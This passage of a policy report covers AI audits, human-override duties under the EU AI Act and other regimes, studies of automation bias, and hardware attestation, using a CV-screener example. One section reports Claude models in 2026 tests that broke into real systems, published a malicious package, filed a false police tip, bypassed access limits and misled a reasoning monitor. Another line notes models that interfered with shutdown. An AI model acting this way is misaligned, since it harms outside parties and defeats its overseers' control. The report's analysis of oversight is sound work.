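### What auditors may see and publish

Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access. An auditor's laptop holding a copy of the weights would be an attractive target for thieves, and the results of biological tests could help someone build a weapon. Brundage and colleagues borrow solutions from company takeovers, where a few people under strict confidentiality agreements examine a rival's secrets in a closed environment. An auditor might work on the developer's premises or on a monitored computer that the developer supplies.

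Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If the developer can see the questions, it can train the next model on them, and the model will then score well without being any safer. Under the proposal, companies would promise not to view, keep or train on the tests without the auditor's consent. Auditors could also plant distinctive text among the questions and later check whether a model had learned it.

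When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors may do. Otherwise, a company could get a clean report by hiding the worst material. The rule would be strong, but it depends on the auditor being able to afford to lose the client.

Most developers negotiate these terms separately with each evaluator and keep them confidential. Some don't disclose who the evaluators are. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what becomes public. OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing agreements. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has proposed a standard, AEF-1, with basic terms on access and independence.

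Brundage and colleagues propose that the board and executives receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and that the public receive a summary or a version with sensitive passages removed. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, and the record would show its objections and the auditor's replies. The Accord requires reports to the board committee but does not require publication. That difference can matter a great deal, as in New York, where some employers paid for an audit and then kept it private. If reports stay private, a CV vendor choosing between two models might learn only that both developers had hired an auditor.

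### Employees who speak to auditors

An audit at AAL-2 or above also depends on employees speaking frankly to outsiders. Suppose a researcher at a developer tells an outside evaluator that a report left out the worst test results, and the company fires her for sharing confidential information. She replies that the evaluator couldn't do its work without those results.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what she disclosed and what she had permission to share. Even if the company is enforcing a genuine confidentiality rule, its remaining staff may conclude that talking to evaluators is dangerous.

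California's SB 53 would only partly protect such an employee. It covers certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with the relevant authority inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. Brundage and colleagues call for protected channels through which employees can tell auditors about withheld information, but the Accord's four layers don't include any. The companies could add such channels to the contracts they are due to sign by 31 December by naming the staff who may speak to the auditor without a manager present and the information those staff may share.

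## What a human override must be able to do

If an audit finds that a CV screener marks down older applicants, someone at the employer or the vendor still has to correct the decisions and, if necessary, switch the system off. Article 14 of the AI Act covers what the provider must build to make this possible, and Article 26 covers what the deployer must add.

### The five abilities in Article 14

A provider must design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. These risks include those from foreseeable misuse, such as an employer treating a score as final when the provider's instructions call it advice.

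The amount of oversight needed depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A screener that only sorts applications for a recruiter who still reads every CV needs less oversight than one that sends rejection emails by itself. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider might build a button that reopens a rejected application, and write in the instructions that a recruiter must read 50 randomly chosen rejections a week. Article 26 obliges the employer, as the deployer, to follow those instructions, but lets it organise its staff as it likes. The software may do nothing if nobody reads the rejections.

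According to Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, the system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
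5. intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

The power to override a system's output is of little use to someone who doesn't understand that output. Suppose a score of 41 means that a CV shares few words with the job advert, but the recruiter thinks it means the applicant is unqualified. She will see no reason to use the override button, even though it works.

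The wording on automation bias is weak, because a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. The non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs and the employer sees whether staff catch them. The CV vendor could plant ten excellent CVs with scores below 30 and count how many of those scores a recruiter overrides. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, since a planted error in live use could harm a real applicant. But recruiters who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

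*Recital 73* of the Act adds that, where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that a system has operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) lists such constraints among the things providers must build. This somewhat overstates the law, because Article 14 doesn't mention them, and recitals help interpret a law but don't create duties.

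Constraints of this kind matter a lot for the agent described earlier, which searches the web and emails applicants, but little for a screener that only returns a number. One example is a mail server that blocks any rejection without a recruiter's approval code, provided the agent can't issue codes or change the server's settings. A written instruction never to send a rejection without approval doesn't count, because the agent may fail to follow it. Engineers can also build limits into hardware, for instance in emergency-stop circuits or in the chips themselves.

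### Who may override, and who may ask

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority is probably the easiest of these to grant only on paper. A recruiter who needs her manager's signature each time she overrides the system, or whose bonus depends on how many vacancies she closes, has less authority than her job description suggests. The Act doesn't specify how much time counts as support, but an auditor could compare the number of cases assigned to each overseer with the hours she has for them.

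These powers belong to the overseer, and Article 14 does not give a rejected applicant the right to make anyone use them. Article 26(11) requires the employer to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The GDPR also lets people demand that a human intervene in some decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them. An employer can try to avoid this rule by having a recruiter click "confirm" on a list of 300 rejections, but a regulator or court may not accept a click as a human decision.

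### Two people for a face match

An AI system's decision usually stands unless someone intervenes, as when a CV screener rejects an applicant. Under the rule for biometric identification, a face match has no effect unless two people confirm it.

*Recital 73* limits the burden by letting the two people work for the same organisation or different ones, and by letting one of them be the person operating the system. It can be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically.

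The rule's value depends on whether the two reviewers judge separately. Suppose a trained reviewer accepts one false match in ten. If two such reviewers make independent mistakes, both will accept only one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and goes along with it, the rate stays at one in ten. Even reviewers who never talk to each other may make the same mistake when two faces are very alike, so the true figure will usually lie in between. According to the contents list from CEN-CENELEC, the European draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause on keeping reviewers independent and another on technically preventing the system from releasing matches that nobody has reviewed.

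The requirement for two people does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force can't waive it on its own. But these are among the most important uses of the technology, so a national law could exempt much of what the rule would otherwise cover. For systems that search recorded footage, Article 26(10) would still bar police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. They would need some further ground, though not necessarily a second reviewer.

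### Disregard, override, reverse, stop

In February 2026, VDE still expected the European standard to cover oversight and logging in a single document. Oversight now has its own part, and the public comment period for the draft ended on 7 October 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires the standard to cover every element of Article 14. CEN-CENELEC says it intends the document not to be specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to specify details such as how many rejected CVs a recruiter should read.

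The draft is for sale, and only its contents list is free. The list has separate headings for four functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe-state transition. These words ordinarily describe different acts, though the draft may define them more narrowly. The table applies the ordinary meanings to the applicant who scored 41 when the cut-off was 60.

| Function | What the recruiter does | What the log should show | Whom it affects |
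|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Reads the CV and decides without using the score | The score, and that a person decided without it | This applicant |
| Override | Replaces "reject" with "invite" before the rejection takes effect | Both decisions, with the recruiter's user code | This applicant |
| Reverse | Reopens the application after the rejection has gone out | The rejection, then the later reversal | This applicant, and perhaps others competing for the job |
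| Safe-state transition | Stops the screener | The time of the stop, who ordered it and which applications are waiting | Everyone who has applied and has no decision yet |

It is hard to disregard a score after seeing it, so the vendor could hide the number until the recruiter has recorded her own judgement. Other software must also not undo an override. If the employer's recruitment system recalculates its shortlist every night from the original scores, an applicant the recruiter invited on Monday may be missing from the list on Tuesday. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed or carried out and the one the person finally chose, which would make such a fault visible.

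How fully a decision can be reversed depends on how much has happened since. A day after the rejection email, the recruiter can write again and put the applicant back on the list. By March, when this applicant complains, someone else may have the job. The employer can apologise, consider her for the next vacancy or pay compensation, but it can't give her back the chance she lost in January. A "reverse" button that only changes a database field from "rejected" to "open" would pass a simple software test without helping her.

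A vendor should also be able to reverse decisions in bulk. If the model released in May turns out to be faulty, reopening its rejections one at a time could take months. If every log entry includes the model version, the vendor can list all the affected applications in a few minutes and let each employer reopen its own.

A safe state has to be safe for the people affected, which can be harder than stopping a program. Even if new applications wait in a queue after the screener halts, rejection emails it scheduled earlier may still go out unless the stop also reaches the mail server. If the vacancy closes before anyone reads the queued applications, those applicants have in effect been rejected. AESIA therefore pairs immediate deactivation with a business continuity plan, which for an employer might mean extending the deadline or bringing in extra readers. In one of AESIA's invented examples,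 a smart insulin pump, simply stopping the device could be dangerous because the patient still needs insulin.

The hosted CV screener needs two stop controls. A recruiter should be able to disconnect her own company, but not the vendor's 499 other customers. The vendor needs a separate control that halts scoring for every customer, and someone who can use it must be on duty.

### How much time there is to react

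Another heading in prEN 18229-3 is "reaction timeframe". Intervention can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm occurs

Suppose an automatic check for suspicious rejections runs once a night, so it may take 24 hours to flag one. A recruiter deals with the flag within another 24 hours, and the correction takes one hour, so the worst case is 49 hours. If rejection emails go out after 48 hours, some corrections will come too late, and many will over a weekend.

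The vendor partly controls how much time there is to intervene. It could hold rejection emails for five days. Applicants would wait somewhat longer, but many decisions that would otherwise need to be reversed could simply be overridden before the emails went out. The vendor could also run the check every hour. If it sends rejections instantly and then argues that nobody could have intervened in time, it caused that problem itself.

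Some systems must act faster than a human can react. Equipment that protects an electricity network may have to isolate a fault in about a tenth of a second, before an operator has read the alarm. The draft has a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". In such cases a provider could reasonably set limits in advance, add an automatic fallback, let people stop the system between events and have them review its actions afterwards. Article 14 leaves room for this, since its measures must be proportionate. CV screening hardly qualifies, because employers can fill jobs without answering applicants within a second. The obstacle to reading every CV is cost rather than technical infeasibility.

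### Why 50,000 applications need alerts and samples

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each application, 50,000 applications take about 1,667 hours. Finishing them in one day would require about 208 reviewers, each working eight hours without breaks. Checking only the 40,000 rejections would still require about 167.

The employers would share the work. If the applications were split equally among 500 employers, each would receive 100 a day, which one recruiter could read in three hours and 20 minutes. That is feasible, but it is roughly the work employers bought the screener to avoid.

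AESIA acknowledges the problem but still leans towards full review. It distinguishes a human in the loop, who validates each action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who checks actions afterwards and can reverse them. It notes that high volumes often make validating each action impossible, but usually recommends it for high-risk systems even then, because harm to fundamental rights can be difficult to undo. Its example is a public aid scheme in which an official looks at each family's application and sets the amount. A case officer with 20 families a day can do that. For the CV screener, the same advice would require someone to approve each of the 40,000 daily rejections.

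The contents list of prEN 18229-3 instead names retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Approval of every decision has no heading of its own outside the clauses on biometrics, although the text may fit it in somewhere. The three categories would presumably look like this for the screener:

- **Retrospective review:** a recruiter reads a random sample of last week's rejections and reopens the wrong ones.
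- **Alert-triggered intervention:** the system holds back an application and calls a recruiter when, for instance, it can't read part of a CV or the score falls within three points of the cut-off.
- **Continuous monitoring:** someone watches live figures, such as the share of applicants rejected per hour, and stops the screener if the share jumps from 80 to 95 percent.

Monitoring totals, alerts and random sampling each miss problems that another can catch. Monitoring totals won't reveal one badly treated applicant. Alerts catch only problems that their designers foresaw, so they may miss a 58-year-old whom the model wrongly scores at 41, because her CV is readable and her score is far from 60. A random sample can include her whatever the fault is, though she probably won't be selected.

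Suppose the employers together assign ten full-time reviewers, who can read 2,400 applications a day, and all of them sample rejections at random. If 1 percent of the 40,000 daily rejections are wrong, 400 people are wrongly rejected each day. The reviewers would read 6 percent of the rejections and come across about 24 of those people. That is enough to show that the screener has a problem, but the other 376 stay rejected until someone looks for the common cause and reopens their cases. Sampling is therefore a good way to audit decisions, but it doesn't work well as an override unless the employer has a procedure for using the errors in the sample to find the remaining ones.

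Alerts can also overwhelm the people who receive them. If the rules flag 2,500 applications a day and the reviewers can handle 2,400, the backlog after 30 days is 3,000 applications. The draft standard has a clause on "overload and conflict". An auditor would naturally ask what happens to a flagged application that nobody reaches in time, because the alert has no effect if the software sends the rejection anyway.

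### Overrides outside the EU

NIST's *Manage*, a page of the playbook for its voluntary framework, deals more with the whole system than with single decisions. Under outcome Manage 2.4, an organisation should have mechanisms and clear responsibilities for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. Superseding a CV screener means bypassing it, for example by sending all CVs to human readers. Disengaging it would leave it installed but disconnected from hiring, and deactivating it would switch it off.

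The playbook suggests setting thresholds in advance that trigger a bypass or deactivation. This is sensible because a manager who must decide during a busy hiring season how much discrimination is too much has a reason to delay. The playbook also adds two recommendations that Article 14 does not cover: after a stop, the organisation should preserve material for forensic and legal review, and it should have criteria for putting the system back into use. Without such criteria, one employee could stop the screener and another could restart it an hour later with the same fault. Appeals and overrides of individual decisions come under a separate outcome, Manage 4.1.

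South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of "high-impact" AI to have a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The government's draft guidelines of September 2025 treated recruitment as a high-impact area, so a CV screener sold in South Korea would probably be covered.

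According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, that month's accompanying draft rules required operators to define when and how people can intervene, provide mechanisms for interruption and rollback, schedule inspections and train staff. Rollback normally means returning to an earlier version of the software. For the CV screener, the vendor would replace the faulty May model with April's, which would protect future applicants but not help those the May model had already rejected. Article 14, by contrast, mentions reversing outputs but not restoring an older version.

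Korean operators must also publish the names and contact details of the people who supervise the system, and keep documents on their safety measures for five years, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The authorities can order corrections. Publishing a name gives a rejected applicant someone to contact, which the EU's Article 14 does not require. It may also expose a junior employee to complaints about decisions that only her superiors can change.

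China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025 by two bodies under the country's internet regulator, says people should "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Sheehan and Singer report that the framework also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations in which people might lose control of an advanced system. A circuit breaker usually trips automatically when a limit someone has chosen is passed, so it can work when nobody is watching or when events move too fast for a person. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

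Organisations that provide a stop button must still decide when in a long task a person should step in. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority addressed this in a voluntary governance framework for AI agents, published in January 2026. It advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. For example, the CV agent might search the web and draft a score by itself, then wait for a recruiter's approval before sending a rejection. This requires far fewer approvals than checking each of the agent's 30 steps. But reviewing 40,000 rejections a day would still take 167 reviewers, so the framework fits best where irreversible actions are rare.

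Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

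A model that accepts shutdown makes an override easier to use, especially if the model is an agent with access to many tools. But training produces a tendency, which the company can test in only a limited number of situations. *Recital 73* instead describes a constraint that holds whatever the system tends to do. A developer would want both the mail server that blocks unapproved rejections and an agent that doesn't try to send them through another server.

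### California's full-shutdown duty

California came close to requiring that developers be able to shut down the largest models. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", halting the training and every copy and modified version under its control.

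The limitation to copies under the developer's control came after objections from people who develop and use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An early version of the bill defined shutdown more broadly, and critics said that no developer could switch off copies on strangers' computers. A company could fulfil the narrower duty, but it left out stolen and downloaded copies, where a shutdown might matter most. The bill also told developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. This is the safe-state problem on a larger scale, since a hospital or a power company may depend on the model by the time it has to be shut down.

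SB 1047 would also have applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters. They would have had to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model, so a shutdown would not have depended on the developer's cooperation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

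## How well human override works in practice

A recruiter's power to override a CV screener prevents harm only if four conditions hold. She has to notice that something is wrong, judge the case correctly, be free to act, and act early enough to make a difference. Suppose recruiters notice 60 percent of the wrong rejections, judge 70 percent of those correctly, feel free to reverse 80 percent of those they judged correctly, and complete 90 percent of the reversals before someone else gets the job. They then rescue

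0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30

or 30 percent of the wrongly rejected applicants, although none of the four figures looks bad. A better override button would do nothing for the 40 percent whose cases nobody noticed.

Most experiments on oversight test judgement, because the researcher gives the participant a case and asks for a decision. Real incidents are more useful as evidence of whether people notice a problem and when they intervene.

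### Recruiters and bankers with fair and discriminatory advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. Most of the team work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In February 2023 they paid 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

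That summer, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two of these people, as if hiring or lending. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair model and 477 had advice from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight the model gave to each characteristic. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

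The warning apparently made little difference, since the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair model's advice removed that tendency but did not reduce bias based on nationality. The generic model's advice led professionals to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians.

The professionals gave the advice little weight. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion (reluctance to rely on a machine) rather than automation bias. But weak influence can still matter over thousands of decisions. If advice raised one group's chance of being chosen over equally good applicants from 50 to 55 percent, the other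 group would get 45 jobs for every 55 that went to the favoured group, an impact ratio of 0.82. That is just above the level at which New York's auditors would look more closely.

A summary by EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy-research unit, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, but support for the second depends on whether oversight is compared with using no AI or with letting the model decide alone. The generic advice made decisions worse for women than using no AI, but the professionals ignored so much of it that they presumably discriminated less than the model would have alone.

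The experiment also can't fully separate poor judgement from unwillingness to act. The generic model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (91 against 85 percent in the hiring version), so a professional who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it even if she saw the bias. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said that in their jobs they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, which an employer could provide at little cost.

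### Training and other remedies

Article 26 of the AI Act relies heavily on training overseers. Qazi and colleagues tested trained overseers in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received correct advice from a chatbot on six written cases. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors could ignore the advice, but diagnostic accuracy averaged about 73 percent in the group given errors and 85 percent in the other. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped, but it didn't fully protect the trained doctors from the chatbot's errors.

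Another remedy, an implicit association test, had a modest effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson and colleagues. In the study, 528 people screened CVs from equally qualified candidates of different races for 16 occupations, with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90 percent of cases. Some participants first took the test, which measures how quickly a person links two ideas, here race and social status. This made them up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes. The gain is worthwhile for a test that takes a few minutes, but most of the AI's influence remained.

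The choices people faced probably explain much of the gap between 55 percent and 90 percent. Wilson's participants had only the recommendation to separate equally good candidates, whereas the Italian and German professionals could also compare education, income and interviews. If so, recruiters are most likely to defer to a CV screener in close cases, where a small bias in the score also has the most effect on who gets the interview.

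Automation bias is also hard to prove in a particular case. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), an authority first has to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided. The provider states how accurate the system should be, but the overseer must also protect fundamental rights, and it is unclear whether the provider's idea of fairness binds her. For now, according to the paper, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove the bias. Planting wrong scores among test CVs, as Spain's AI agency suggests, avoids part of the problem because the tester knows the right answers, but it works only for errors that everyone agrees are errors.

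### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a public-policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. If people can't catch a system's errors, the rule creates a false sense of security, and an agency can adopt a flawed system without defending it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

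This could happen with the CV screener. The vendor might promise in its brochure that "a recruiter always makes the final decision". If someone shows two years later that the screener marks down older applicants, the vendor could reply that recruiters at 500 employers approved every rejection, even though those recruiters had two minutes per CV and no way to compare scores by age.

Green would require a government agency to justify using the algorithm and to produce evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the system. The AI Act partly answers his objection, since the provider has its own duties on testing and documentation and can't meet them by pointing to a recruiter. But Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively without setting an error-detection rate that would show they can.

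The best reply to Green is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania. A tool gave call workers a risk score for each family, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Nobody had told the workers which scores were wrong, but they were less likely to follow those scores, even where overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. Unlike participants in most laboratory studies, they had listened to the caller and could look up records, so they had other grounds for doubting a score.

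HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, similarly concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable when an application is ambiguous. This is a reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't show how often that person is right.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) helps to explain why studies disagree. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better alone (a small standardised difference of −0.23). Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI alone. So Green is likely to be right about a recruiter who has only the information the screener used and less time to review it, and wrong about a hotline worker who has heard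 the call.

An employer could find out which description fits a given system by taking cases with known answers and comparing the system alone, the person alone, and the two together, counting both mistaken and correct overrides. Suppose reviewers could read all 40,000 of a day's rejections, of which 400 are wrong. If they reverse 60 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the right ones, they make 240 correct reversals and 792 mistaken ones. The log would show 1,032 reversals, which would look like vigilant oversight even though about three in four were errors. This could still be worthwhile in recruitment, where a mistaken reversal may lead only to an unnecessary interview. It might not be for a bank reviewing loan refusals, where a mistaken reversal could mean lending to someone who doesn't repay.

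### The unintended actions of Claude models in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its Claude models acted on real computer systems during tests. The overseers were engineers at one of the best-resourced AI companies, and they had detailed transcripts of what the models did.

The most serious cases involved capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models then broke into real organisations' systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. It was online for about an hour, and 15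 real systems installed it before the repository's own security software removed it.

| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it or reported it | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | January | Found in August | Anthropic was collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer |
| Three models break into three organisations' systems | From April | Found on 24 July | OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident on 21 July |
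| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police site | 18 July | Reported to the police on 7 October | A review of model activity that began in July |

Noticing was the weakest condition. The seven runs in the break-in cases each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching would have had time to stop most of them, but nobody was watching. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either.

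Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review on Thursday 23 July. It halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day, identified the three incidents on Friday and told the organisations on Monday. Its staff evidently had the authority to stop the tests. But by the time they did, all three incidents had already happened, the earliest about three months before.

The initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. People would have needed more than 300,000 hours to read them at two minutes each. Anthropic says the search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a weak test, and a Claude model reviewing Claude's work may share its blind spots.

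The incidents were also difficult to judge. In July Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), partly because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the systems were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that assessment in September because it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It now concluded that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after the event, the software missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's text led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

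Before the incidents, Anthropic's automated checks had flagged faulty training tasks, such as ones that a model could pass by cheating, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives. Those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company was creating tasks faster than it could vet them, and each flag needed a person's decision, so the reviewers faced much the same pressure as a recruiter with a queue of alerts.

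Anthropic's main remedy is a classifier, a small program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious, which now monitors high-risk tests as they run. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person, so preventing harm no longer depends on how quickly someone notices. Anthropic found that the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when checked against the known incidents, though new kinds of incident are harder to catch.

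The company also asked outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved, and to state which targets are off limits. Checking that the task can be solved matters because a model given an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it. In the January case, the model broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task. Anthropic also signed an agreement with the evaluator METR for an independent investigation in which employees may share confidential information.

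Anthropic also couldn't rely on the models to stop by themselves. One model stopped its attack when it concluded the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Some models have also interfered with shutdown in experiments, which is a reason to have stops that don't depend on the model's cooperation.

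### The false tip in Philadelphia

The false tip was far less serious, but it shows how long an error can go unnoticed even when there is a record of it. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it was given a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form as though it might have information about a killing. The police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

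The police site had a record of the tip throughout those 81 days, and a spam filter rather than a human override kept it from wasting detectives' time. Requiring a person to approve any form before a model submits it would have prevented the episode.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes other cases from tests and everyday internal use. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified each agency.

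Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models, to make them less likely to work around a restriction when they should stop. In the meantime, it has cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cut-off will last until the company is confident that it can monitor and control its agents, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, an article on a Ukrainian technology site. It makes the tests less realistic, because many of the tasks Anthropic sells its models for involve the live web, but it prevents the models from sending false tips through police websites even when no one is monitoring them.

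## How a chip can prove what software ran

An auditor who tests version 4.2.1 of the CV screener in January can't see which version the vendor's servers run in February. The log may show "4.2.1" beside every score, but the vendor's software writes that entry. Remote attestation gives the auditor a second source, a statement signed by the hardware about which software it is running. The auditor can check this statement remotely, without taking the machine owner's word.

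### Attestation step by step

The process starts in the factory, where the maker puts a secret key into the chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a signing key that the company fuses into each GPU (the kind of chip that runs most large AI models) and never exposes to software or the host computer. The maker also issues a certificate for the matching public key. The component that holds the secret key is called the root of trust because every later check depends on it.

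When the machine starts, a small piece of code that the owner can't replace hashes the next piece of software before running it. That software hashes the piece after it, and so on up to the scoring program. The chip combines the results in the same way as a hash chain in a log:

m(i) = H(m(i−1), H(software i))

Like the head of a log, the last value, m, changes if the vendor replaces any piece.

The auditor now sends the machine a random number r that she has never used before. The chip answers with

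(r, m, Sign(r, m))

where Sign stands for a digital signature made with the chip's secret key. She checks four things:

1. The maker's certificate covers the public key, so the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The signature fits r and m.
3. The number r is the one she just sent.
4. The value m is on her list of approved software.

The random number stops the vendor from recording a good answer in January and replaying it after a change of software in February.

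Someone also has to act on the result. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article from an industry body that writes hardware-security standards, points out that attestation has no effect if the verifier only logs results where nobody looks. One way to enforce the result is to encrypt the model and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes. In the CV example, the employers' recruitment software could withhold all CVs until the vendor's server passes.

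The list of approved values takes more work than the cryptography. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show how it behaves, so it is of little use until someone has examined the program. Trusted Computing Group suggests either a single vetted audit that all customers rely on or publishing the software so that anyone can inspect it. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes attested AI for judging applications for public money, Microsoft's Azure cloud already publishes which versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt it has approved. The system prompt, the standing instruction that a language model receives with every request, belongs on the list because a vendor could add "prefer recent graduates" to it and disadvantage older applicants without changing the model.

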